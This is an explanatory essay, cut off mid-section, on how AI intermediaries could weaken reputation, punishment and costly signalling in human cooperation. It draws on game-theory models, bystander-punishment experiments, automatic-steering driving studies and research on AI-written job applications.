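# How AI intermediaries could weaken the mechanisms that sustain human cooperation

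## How reputation and punishment sustain cooperation among strangers

Biologists and economists define cooperation as giving something up so that someone else benefits. Humans do this on a larger scale than other mammals, often for people who are not relatives and whom they are unlikely to meet again. They give blood, recycle, report crimes and send goods to buyers they will never see. Explanations of how this can last usually start with the fact that other people see how someone behaves. They tell others, who then treat cheats worse than honest people.

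Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act as intermediaries in these dealings, writing, deciding, judging or enforcing on behalf of one or more of the people involved. An intermediary's effect on cooperation depends on which of the mechanisms that sustain it, such as reputation or punishment, the system affects. Researchers had worked out much of how these mechanisms operate among humans, through models and experiments, before such systems existed.

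### The donation game

The theory starts from the donation game, in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If b is 3 and c is 1, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. In a single encounter, the donor gets nothing back for helping and so does better by refusing.

The same holds if both people get a turn as donor. Two helpers end with 2 each (3 received minus 1 given up) and two refusers with 0, but when a refuser meets a helper, the refuser ends with 3 and the helper with −1. Refusing is therefore the better choice against either kind of partner, although two refusers do worse than two helpers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) analyses the game in a population where the behaviour that earns most spreads by inheritance or imitation. Refusers out-earn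 helpers in every mixed population, so the helpers dwindle and average earnings fall. Helping can last only if another mechanism changes the payoffs.

One such mechanism is direct reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped them. This is worthwhile when the same pair meets repeatedly. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the pair will meet again. A tit-for-tat player helps first and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players each earn 2 a round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. Someone who always refuses gains 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping earns more when 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, which happens when w exceeds one third; Nowak's general condition is w > c/b. Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, because one accidental refusal sets two players retaliating against each other. A more forgiving version, which overlooks a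 refusal with probability 1 − c/b (two thirds here), copes better.

Reciprocity suits neighbours and regular customers, but it does little to sustain cooperation between people who meet only once. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) also note in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* that reciprocity can sustain cooperation between two people but tends to collapse in larger groups.

### Indirect reciprocity and the chance of being known

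Under indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation, so a donor who helps one person is later helped by others. Nowak likens direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. The donor and recipient don't have to meet again, but donors need information about recipients' reputations. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient refuses to help others.

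A refuser who enters this population still gets help from donors who have not heard about the refusals, which is worth 3(1 − q) on average. A helper earns 2. If donors know half of the people they meet, the refuser earns 1.5, which is less than a helper. If they know only a quarter, the refuser earns 2.25, which is more, and others will start to copy the refuser. The two earn the same at q = 1/3, so cooperation fails once q drops below that. The general condition for cooperation is q > c/b, which Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund first set out in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

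That threshold applies to a population where helping is already the custom. Nowak also gives a stricter condition, under which a single helper among refusers has better-than-chance odds of founding a population of helpers. With b = 3 and c = 1, this condition requires q to exceed three fifths. In the model, a community needs much less information to maintain cooperation than to rebuild it.

Low q can have different causes, and they affect cooperation differently. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared a world where bystanders miss many acts with one where donors often cannot find out a recipient's reputation. Missed acts do not harm cooperation. If bystanders see one act in ten, each act is a tenth as likely to count, but the reputation it earns lasts ten times as long, so the two effects cancel exactly. Unavailable reputations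 do harm cooperation, which again requires that q times b exceed c. Kim and Murase explain that the cancellation holds only if people stay around long enough for a bad reputation to be worth repairing and agree about who has one.

Laboratory experiments support this account. Players usually receive money and repeatedly choose whether to give some of it to another player who will never be able to return the favour. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviewed these experiments. Players gave more when they knew how the recipient had treated others, and much more when they knew that others would learn of their own choice. It is less clear whether giving was profitable. Generous players ended one experiment with slightly less money than the others, but ended another, which had more rounds and fuller histories, with the most. Some players also gave when they knew that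 nobody would hear of it, which self-interest cannot explain.

### How observers judge a refusal

Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an action earns a good or a bad reputation. When the recipient has a good reputation, helping earns the donor a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, but the rules differ over what a donor should do when the recipient has a bad reputation.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
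|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring judges donors only by whether they help, regardless of whom, which makes it the least demanding rule for observers. But reputation deters cheats only if donors refuse to help them, and under image scoring a donor who refuses a cheat saves 1, gains a bad reputation, and then loses help worth 3 from everyone who knows of it. The donor therefore does better to help the cheat. Nowak and Sigmund likewise note that donors who discriminate are worse off for punishing bad players. Kim and Murase show algebraically that helping good people is worthwhile when qb exceeds c, and that under image scoring the same condition makes refusing bad people a losing move. Accordingly, where donors respond to a bad reputation only by refusing help, none of the rules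 that Kim and Murase find able to sustain full cooperation both credits helping a bad recipient and penalises refusing one.

Under both simple standing and stern judging, refusing to help a cheat is justified, so the refuser keeps a good reputation. A donor who helps a cheat also keeps a good reputation under simple standing, but loses it under stern judging. Excusing such donors is risky. When nearly everyone is in good standing, people who help indiscriminately do as well as people who check reputations first, so their numbers can drift upwards. Nowak and Sigmund describe how people who refuse to help may then spread, because enough others will help them without checking.

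Under shunning, bad reputations spread because a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help. According to Kim and Murase's equation for how reputations spread, only half of a shunning population is in good standing when every reputation is known and errors are rare. Shunning can support full cooperation only if some recipients' reputations are unknown, because donors can then regain good standing by helping those recipients.

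Observers need information about past dealings to judge whether a refusal to cooperate was justified. If Ann refuses to cooperate with Carl, they must know Carl's reputation and whether he deserved it, which depends on the people he had dealt with before, whose reputations depend on still earlier dealings. Observers must also agree about reputations. If Ann believes that Carl is a cheat but Ben believes that he is honest, Ben will see her refusal as unprovoked and think less of her. Somebody who trusts Ann will then think that Ben's friends treat her unfairly, so the disagreement about Carl leads to disagreements about other people.

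### Gossip

People see few of the acts on which others' reputations rest, so most of what they know comes by word of mouth. Theorists had long assumed that gossip would resolve disagreements about reputations. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip this takes. In the model, everyone first forms a private opinion of each donor from one observed act, then gossips. In one version, people consult random peers and adopt their views. In the other, some share of them consult a single common source. The two versions are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are converted, and in each, disagreement destroys cooperation if there is less than a minimum amount of gossip. False gossip could help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether it flattered or maligned its subjects and by how much.

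Gossip takes up the teller's time while the listener gets the warning, so it is not obvious why people do it. Xinyue Pan, Michele Gelfand and two colleagues studied this question in a simulation with the same stakes as above, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a brief from a Stanford University research centre, describes the results. By the end, 90 percent of the simulated agents gossiped and 78 percent cooperated. Most agents were opportunists. 57 percent exploited any partner who looked easy to exploit, and another 18 percent cooperated only with gossipers. These agents sustained gossip because they were cautious around gossipers, which gave gossipers a private reward. When the modellers let gossip spread information but removed this deterrent effect, gossiping did not take hold. The simulation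 can establish only that gossip could have evolved this way, but it suggests that gossip depends on people having some reason to fear the gossiper.

### Punishment by bystanders

Third-party punishment is any penalty imposed by someone the offence did not harm, from criticism or refusal to deal up to a fine. Fines can partly substitute for information about reputations. In Kim and Murase's model, suppose donors both refuse to help people with a bad reputation and fine them, and each fine costs the donor 0.5 and the person fined 4. A person with a bad reputation then loses 7 (the 3 in forgone help plus the fine). With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation survives at q as low as 1/7, compared with 1/3 without fines. The gain disappears if people are often given the wrong reputation or often fail to help when they meant to, because fines then become so frequent that everyone may end up poorer than if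 nobody had ever helped.

When the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published their experiments with Zurich students in 2004, only a few studies had looked at whether real bystanders would penalise a stranger. In their main experiment, player A received 100 points, convertible into money, and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them on fining A, with each point spent taking 3 from A. The players were anonymous and met only once, and the instructions never used the word "punish". C had nothing to gain from fining A, so a selfish C would have spent nothing.

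About 60 percent of the 22 players in C's position fined A for any gift below half, and they fined more heavily the less A gave. When A gave nothing, C spent an average of 14 points on the fine, which took 42 points from A. Most of the recipients had expected such fines. A still ended up with more by giving nothing, keeping about 58 points after the fine compared with 50 for a fair split.

Fehr and Fischbacher then had bystanders watch a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players could keep 10 points or give them to the other, who would receive triple. Of 24 bystanders, 46 percent fined a player who kept the points while the partner cooperated, and the average fine of 10 points erased the defector's gain. When both players kept their points, only 21 percent fined anyone, and the average fine fell below 2 points. Bystanders therefore punished the same act more when the partner had cooperated,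 as simple standing and stern judging would predict, although the two players moved at the same time and neither was responding to a known offence.

Victims punished more harshly than bystanders. In a further experiment with 92 students, each 10 points that A withheld drew a fine of nearly 14 from the person A had short-changed and about 6 from an outsider. A therefore lost money by withholding points when the victim could punish, but still made money when only an outsider could. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, relay the caution that the experiment had only one bystander, and that several small fines might add up in a crowd. Bystanders might also fail to punish if each leaves it to the others. Nearly all such experiments also make the players anonymous to exclude other motives, but Sigmund (2012) points out that people outside the laboratory usually know something about those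 they deal with and care about their own image.

Zurich students are also a narrow sample. In a study published in 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran a version of the bystander game in 33 communities from 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Player C could give up a fifth of their stake to take three times that amount from A. Willingness to punish in this way varied greatly and rose with the size of the community, even after the researchers controlled for income, schooling and dependence on markets. People in the smallest communities mostly did not punish, while the most common response in the largest was to punish anything less than an equal split.

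The villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji illustrate how small communities can enforce norms without paying to punish offenders. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found them far less willing than American students to pay to penalise others, and most accepted even an offer of nothing when they could have rejected it. They still made fairly generous offers themselves. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, the village keeps order by withdrawing protection from families in bad standing. If a family repeatedly breaks the rules, neighbours with a grudge can rob it without consequences. When one family worked on Sundays, thieves took its cooking pots and crops, and someone burnt one of its fields. The villagers would normally have hunted down the culprit, but they let it pass. Open punishment would be dangerous where the offender's relatives live next door and nobody can move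 away. Experiments with fines therefore measure one local form of enforcement, common in large and mobile societies, and a low score in them does not show that norms go unenforced.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing requires personal sacrifice and its benefits are shared, so each person prefers that others do it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. A group could punish those who fail to punish, but that also requires sacrifice, so each person would again prefer to leave it to others.

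Henrich and Muthukrishna review several answers. If the group picks one member at random to do the punishing, that member can't leave it to others. People willing to punish can also announce it and act only when enough others have done the same, so nobody has to act alone. The Fijian arrangement avoids the problem because the people who punish keep the pots they take.

Indirect reciprocity also offers a way to punish free riders at no cost, because refusing to help saves the refuser money. In a model that Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd published in 2004, people first choose whether to contribute to a common project, and later decide whether to help one another in pairs. They can refuse to help someone who did not contribute without losing standing themselves. Laboratory experiments have since supported the model. The penalty works only if the rule for judging reputations excuses these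 refusals. Image scoring does not excuse them, so people who refuse to help a free rider damage their own reputations.

The remaining answer is that punishment can be a costly signal, an act that conveys information because it is harder for people who lack the quality it displays. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2016 that punishing a cheat can signal trustworthiness in this way. If punishing is easier for trustworthy people than for others, onlookers can reasonably prefer punishers as partners, and the benefits of those later partnerships make up for the burden of punishing. Deterrence, which benefits the public, is a by-product. For this to work, onlookers must see the punishment and attribute it to the punisher's own choice, and they must also read it as a sign of good character. Henrich and Muthukrishna doubt that this last condition holds everywhere. In many societies people would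 see punishing a stranger as an attack, and on Yasawa nobody admired the punishers.

### Learning what to enforce

Reputation and punishment can work only when people share an idea of what counts as an offence. Henrich and Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, argue that children learn this from the people around them, especially those who are successful, respected or similar to themselves. Children learn how to behave in a situation and, at the same time, how to judge others in it. Once enough people have learned both, the behaviour becomes a norm, and anyone who departs from it faces disapproval or worse.

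House and colleagues tested this learning directly in 2020 with 833 children and 255 adults in eight populations, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to residents of Berlin. Each participant could take two rewards and leave an anonymous partner with none, or take one and give the partner one. Before choosing, they watched a video in which an adult from their own community said that the equal choice was good, that the selfish choice was good, or that both were acceptable. Across the populations, children shifted towards whatever the adult had endorsed. In middle childhood, from about six to eleven, their choices also became more like those that adults in their community thought right, so children's choices differed more between populations.

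People learn more in this way than a list of penalties. Among the adults, both a person's own view of the correct choice and the community's prevailing view predicted behaviour. Psychologists say that people internalise a norm when they come to follow it because they think it right, and the players who gave money in secret presumably had done so. Internalised norms make enforcement easier because fewer people need watching, but each new generation still has to learn them from other people's examples and reactions.

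In these models, a population facing the same costs and benefits can settle into general cooperation or general refusal, depending on where it starts. The same mechanisms can sustain a useless or harmful norm just as firmly. A small change in how well people know one another, or in how many are willing to punish, may make no visible difference for a long time and then tip the whole group from one state to the other.

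### Four places for an AI

An AI intermediary can take four positions in this system. One is as a writer of the apologies, recommendations, complaints and gossip through which people learn about one another. The effort behind such messages is part of what they convey, so an AI that removes the effort could weaken them as costly signals. It could also change which reports reach whom, and so raise or lower q.

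As a delegate, the AI acts in a person's place, for instance by dividing money, setting a price or driving a car. This could weaken the link between an act and a person's reputation. Onlookers may see what happened but not know whether to hold it against the owner, and then they learn little about whom to trust next time.

When people ask a language model who behaved badly, it judges by its own assessment rule, which may differ from theirs. If many people consulted the same model, it would act like the single gossip source described by Kawakatsu and colleagues. People would agree more, which helps cooperation, but they would also share the model's mistakes.

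An AI enforcer detects offences and imposes the penalty, or urges others to. Punishing is no burden to a machine, so this could solve the second-order free-rider problem. But people learn nothing about a human bystander's character when a machine imposes the penalty, and those who seldom have to object to bad conduct may lose the reason and the habit.

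## Automatic steering and the collapse of turn-taking between drivers

Drivers who meet on a road too narrow for both must decide who pulls over. If the same two meet often, they can take turns, which is a form of direct reciprocity. Driver-assistance systems now make part of this decision for them and so act as simple delegates. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how such systems affect turn-taking. In the experiments, 150 pairs of people in the United States used the internet to drive small robot cars on a model road.

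The two cars started at opposite ends of the road, and each driver saw it through a camera on the car. Drivers could change speed or move off the road, where the car lost 75 percent of its speed. In each of ten rounds, a driver's bonus began at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds got nothing. Partners stayed together for all ten rounds, so a driver who gave way in one round could hope the partner would give way in the next.

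The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of four kinds of car. Manual cars only gave a warning when they came close to an obstacle. Auto-braking cars also stopped once, at a fixed distance, and left the driver to decide what to do. Auto-steering cars swerved off the road if the driver kept going after the warning. The fourth kind had both systems. Partners had the same kind of car and knew it. Half of the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared over the sender's car in the other driver's view. This made eight conditions with 15 pairs in each. The other 30 pairs took part in a separate test in which the assistance changed halfway through.

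### How steering help changes the game

Game theorists call this situation the chicken game. Let b be the value of a clear run along the road, and c the time and effort lost by swerving. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns b. A driver who swerves earns b − c. If both go straight, they crash and earn 0. With auto-steering, two drivers who both go straight each earn b − c* instead, where c* is the loss from an automatic swerve. This loss can be smaller than c because the car leaves the road only at the last moment. The table uses b = 4, c = 2 and c* = 1.5.

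| Your choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual car | 0 (crash) | b = 4 |
| Go straight, auto-steering | b − c* = 2.5 | b = 4 |
| Swerve, either car | b − c = 2 | b − c = 2 |

In a manual car, going straight is better against a driver who swerves (4 rather than 2), but swerving is better against one who goes straight (2 rather than 0). Drivers who take turns earn 4 and 2 alternately, an average of 3 a round. With auto-steering, going straight is better in both cases, because it now earns 2.5 against a driver who does the same. If both drivers therefore go straight, both cars swerve at the last moment and each driver earns 2.5 a round, less than the average of 3 from taking turns.

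Auto-steering also removes a selfish reason to give way first. In a manual car, a driver facing someone who won't swerve gains 2 by swerving, and the other driver may give way in the next round. With auto-steering, the same driver loses 0.5 by swerving. The loss would still be worthwhile if the other driver reciprocated, since the first driver would then earn 4 instead of 2.5 in the next round. Repeated meetings could therefore sustain turn-taking with auto-steering too, but one driver would have to give way first, trusting the other to reciprocate.

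The example also depends on the size of c*, the cost of an automatic swerve. Drivers who take turns each pay c every other round, or c/2 on average, so turn-taking earns more than automatic swerving only if c* is greater than c/2. If c* is less than c/2, drivers who stop taking turns lose no money.

### How often drivers took turns

Shirado and colleagues counted a round as turn-taking if it belonged to a sequence in which the partners alternated giving way, switching every one or two rounds. The table gives the share of rounds that met this definition.

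| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None (manual) | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Auto-braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Auto-steering | 0% | 0% |
| Auto-braking and auto-steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Pairs with auto-steering alone never took turns in 300 rounds. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 35 percent of manual rounds but only 5 percent of auto-steering rounds. Crashes, which ended 11 percent of manual rounds, were also rarer with auto-steering.

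The evidence that braking help supports reciprocity is weaker. Without messages, auto-braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 35 to 49 percent, but the small rise in turn-taking could have been due to chance. The higher rates of turn-taking occurred with messages, and they come from few people. The 24.7 percent for manual cars is 37 rounds out of 150, which four pairs could have produced.

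### Why braking and steering had different effects

Turn-taking requires one driver to give way early enough for the other to notice and drive through, and the other to return the favour later. Shirado and colleagues analysed individual rounds and found that swerving slowly and from a distance helped with the first step, while exchanging messages helped with the second.

Auto-braking stopped the cars facing each other, which gave the drivers more time, but one of them still had to decide to move aside. With auto-steering, drivers sped up. In 97 percent of cases where they could not exchange messages, they had not swerved by the time the warning came. Even when one driver swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit.

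Messaging could not repair this because drivers with auto-steering rarely used it. They sent at least one message only 15 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in manual cars. Many of those messages never reached the other driver, who had already gone past, so a message was received only 5 percent of the time. Drivers also had less to discuss, since someone who intends to go straight regardless has no use for an invitation to go ahead.

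The cars with both systems help separate the effect of the payoffs from other causes. These cars stopped once and then, if the driver kept going, slowed sharply and swerved. This took longer than swerving by hand, so c* was greater than c. If c* were 2.5 in the example, going straight when the other driver did too would earn 1.5, so swerving, which earns 2, would again be better. When drivers couldn't send messages, those in these cars gave way about as often as those with auto-braking alone. But they seldom took turns, and being able to send messages didn't change that.

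Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers who cannot collide head-on may stop seeing the road as a problem shared with the other driver. That would explain the result, but the lower stakes might too. These drivers lost some time when they failed to coordinate, whereas in a manual car they could lose the whole bonus.

The researchers also scored driving on a scale from self-interest to altruism. The share scored as purely self-interested rose from 14 percent in manual cars to 79 percent with auto-steering. Drivers get no credit for automatic swerves under this score, on the grounds that the driver did not intend to help anyone. Drivers left the swerve to the car 88 percent of the time without messages and 71 percent with them, and the shares of driving scored as purely self-interested were also 88 and 71 percent, to the nearest percent. The score therefore mostly reflects how often people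 let the car steer, and is not separate evidence that they cared less about their partners.

### After the assistance stopped

In the separate test, 15 pairs drove manually for five rounds and then with auto-steering for five. Another 15 pairs used auto-steering first. All the pairs could send messages, and the researchers told them about the change before the sixth round.

Drivers who gained auto-steering quickly began to drive faster, swerve later, send fewer messages and give way less often. When drivers lost it, their speed, swerving and messaging did not measurably change, and they gave way no more often than the researchers would have expected if the assistance had stayed on, even though crashes were possible again.

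One explanation is that each driver had learned to expect no concessions from the other. This would fit models of cooperation in which a group's starting point determines where it settles. But five rounds is a short time, and a test with so few pairs could have missed a modest recovery. Each driver also kept the same partner, so the result could come from either the pair's shared history or a habit that each driver would carry to someone new.

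### Physical and virtual roads

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the result depended on driving real objects. It compared robot cars on a physical track with simulated cars on a virtual one, using 120 pairs of people. Each pair drove with or without auto-steering, and with or without messages.

Again, no pair using auto-steering took turns, on either track, with or without messaging. In manual cars, the effect of the track depended on messaging. Drivers who could send messages took turns in 24.7 percent of rounds on the physical track and 17.3 percent on the virtual one. Drivers who could not send messages took turns in 4.7 percent of rounds on the physical track and 15.3 percent on the virtual one. The physical track seems to have made messages more effective, but it also led people to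 swerve later, which made coordination harder for those who could not communicate.

Drivers' comments after the game reflect the same difference. One driver with auto-steering had aimed for the largest bonus and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Several manual drivers on the physical track described a joint plan, and one wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

The follow-up comes from largely the same team, and its physical-track results almost match those of 2023, so it is not an independent replication. Its new evidence comes mainly from the virtual track and shows that the effect of auto-steering does not require a physical car.

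### How far the result carries

In the 2023 experiment, drivers with auto-steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than manual drivers and earned about 12 cents more a round. They even earned more than the pairs who managed to take turns, unlike in the worked example, where drivers lose by abandoning turn-taking. Either an automatic swerve cost less than half as much as a manual one, or taking turns reduced earnings in ways the example's simple payoffs leave out, such as by making drivers slow down to see what the other would do.

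Shirado and colleagues describe the gap in earnings as a surcharge of about 15 percent that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the drivers did not choose their cars, so the gap cannot show what they would have been willing to pay. The survey is better evidence that drivers valued reciprocity, because they were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

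If assisted drivers are faster and crash less, losing turn-taking matters mainly when they still need it, such as when the system is off or the other driver doesn't have one. The switch-off test gives some reason for concern about what happens when the system is off. Neither experiment paired assisted drivers with unassisted ones, because partners always had the same equipment.

Both experiments also kept the same two people together, so they tested direct reciprocity, not reputation. Drivers on a busy road seldom meet again, and courtesy there depends more on general customs. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, oncoming drivers let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead when the light turns green. Automatic steering might weaken such customs too, but two-person games cannot show that. A real collision would also cost far more than a $1.50 bonus, so people might be less willing to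 rely on automatic steering.

The device reacts to distance, regardless of who is approaching or who gave way last time. A system that tracked both could take turns on its owner's behalf, and in the worked example two such systems would earn their owners the full 3 a round. The experiments tested only one steering rule, so their results may not hold for others. The same group has also studied AI that suggests messages, which is closer to how people use language models.

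### Programming a car in advance

People can cooperate more when they act through a machine than when they act directly. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found this in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), which reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Participants decided whether a car should run its air conditioning, which would make them more comfortable but harm the environment.

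Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four and could not communicate. They chose ten times whether to turn on the air conditioning in their car. Half decided on the spot, while the others programmed an autonomous car in advance. Those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

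Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The second suggested that programming in advance has this effect because it makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent in people's minds. In the third, people still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car along the way. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how others had behaved, so acting through a machine did not stop them from responding to their partners. In the fifth, the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma with no cars. The researchers had expected acting through a machine to make people more selfish, according to *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), a press release from Gratch's institute, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies.

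These findings are compatible with the driving experiments because the machines did different things. The programmers still decided how to treat other people, but they did so earlier and with less temptation, and the car carried out their choice without changing the payoffs. Auto-steering removed the penalty for refusing to give way, and its built-in rule took over if the driver did nothing. Whether acting through a machine suppresses cooperation therefore depends partly on whether the owner still makes the choice that affects other people, and whether the machine protects the owner from the consequences of being uncooperative. Someone who delegates to a language model may let it decide much more than an air-conditioning setting.

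Other researchers have also found that people cooperate more when they act through machines. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups facing a shared risk cooperated more when artificial agents played on their behalf, although the benefit was smaller when humans and agents played together. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, which compares Chinese participants with those in similar studies abroad, reports more cooperation among people who programmed their cars in advance. In one part of that study, the system made initial decisions that participants could change, and participants cooperated more in the end when those initial decisions were more cooperative.

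That gives whoever chooses the settings some influence over how people treat one another. In the experiments by de Melo and his colleagues, only the owners chose them. As Carne notes, governments and manufacturers may also have a say in practice, and their interests can differ from the owners'.

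## AI-written messages as evidence of effort and character

Most people who use a language model in their dealings with others ask it to write messages rather than make decisions. It drafts an apology to a friend, a thank-you to a colleague or a job application, and they send the result under their own name. Readers of such messages also draw conclusions about the sender. A tailored application suggests that the applicant studied the job, and a careful apology suggests regret. These inferences hold only as long as such messages take effort to write.

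### How a cheap message loses its information

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 points to someone who apologises. Writing a careful apology takes time and causes discomfort, which together subtract 3 points for a sincere person and 12 for an insincere person, who has to work out what a sorry person would say. The sincere person gains 7 points by writing one and the insincere person would lose 2, so only sincere people write careful apologies, and the reader can believe all of them.

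An AI then reduces the effort of writing an apology to 1 for both people. Both now write, because anyone who sends nothing still looks insincere. If half of the offenders are sincere, the reader should now assume each apology has a 50 percent chance of being meant, which makes it worth 5 to the person who sends it. The insincere person, who used to get nothing, ends up with 4, and the sincere person drops from 7 to 4. This can happen even if writing still takes the insincere person more effort, as long as that effort is less than the 5 the apology brings.

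In practice the sorting was never perfect, because some sincere people write badly and some insincere people write well. The next table shows what a reader should conclude when 50 offenders are sincere and 50 are insincere.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere people who send a careful apology | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Insincere people who send a careful apology | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
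| Chance that a careful apology is sincere | 40/50 = 80% | 45/90 = 50% |
| Chance that a careless apology is sincere | 10/50 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |

A message is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere people are more likely than insincere people to send it. Before AI they were four times as likely to send it, but afterwards they are no more likely, so the probability that the sender is sincere stays at 50 percent, as it was before the message arrived. A careless apology also becomes weaker evidence of insincerity.

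Cooperation can end when AI lets insincere offenders write careful apologies too. If trusting an offender again gains the reader 1 when the apology is sincere and loses 2 when it is not, the reader benefits on average only when the chance of sincerity is above two thirds. Readers used to forgive people who wrote carefully because the care raised that chance enough. If it no longer does, they have no reason to forgive anyone.

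### Job applications on a freelance marketplace

The most detailed evidence about such a change comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by submitting a price, called a bid, and a written proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the bid is valuable to them.

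The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Galdin and Silbert split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own AI writing tool and recorded which proposals came from the tool, but employers could not see this information.

To measure the signal, the researchers had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. Proposals that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The researchers also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

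In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers valued tailoring in particular, since scores on the general criteria had no detectable effect. They had good reason to value it, because a given worker's score rose when they spent longer on an application, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Accounting for the time spent removed about 40 percent of that link, which suggests that the proposal was useful largely as evidence of attention.

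By 2024 the same improvement in score was worth only $15. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that workers spent longer on tended to score lower. Although scores varied more than before, they no longer predicted five-star work. The time a worker had spent on a proposal still did, but employers could no longer infer it from the text.

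### Who gains and who loses when the signal fails

Comparing the two periods cannot show which workers lost, because AI may also have changed the jobs on offer and how well people did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability, a, and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and an amount of writing effort, e. The effort costs the worker e²/(2 exp(a)), so the same effort costs a more able worker less. On average, more effort produces a better proposal. Employers estimate ability from the proposal and the worker's visible characteristics, then either hire the worker with the best combination of expected ability and price or hire nobody.

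The researchers inferred each worker's ability and cost from the worker's bid and effort, assuming that both were sensible choices. Estimated ability had a correlation of 0.55 with the proposal's score. Reputation, country and arrival time together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge it by.

They then simulated the same market with writing costs at zero and proposals that carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, which made it hard for them to compete on price instead. Among the fifth of workers with the highest costs, hiring fell by 24 percent for the most able and rose by 39 percent for the least able. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before,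 since they got weaker workers but paid less.

These shifts come from a simulation in which the signal disappears completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The model also estimates ability from how much effort people put into applying, so it partly assumes that effort reveals ability. The five-star ratings support that assumption, but only for people who got hired.

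*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the introduction of the writing tool on the same platform, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. Workers with access to the tool tailored their letters more closely to the job, and those whose earlier letters were generic improved most. The link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, weakened by 52 percent overall, by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but the drop suggests that employers also gave less weight to letters people had written themselves.

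Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, but they did not measure the ability of the people hired. Their findings are consistent with the simulation, in which the hiring rate barely changed while the mix of people hired changed a good deal.

### Apologies, thanks and blame

Someone who receives an apology wants to know about the sender's character, rather than the ability and attention that matter to an employer. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how judgments of character change when a message is labelled as written with AI help. In two experiments, 399 American participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, and then read a message from him. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so only the label differed.

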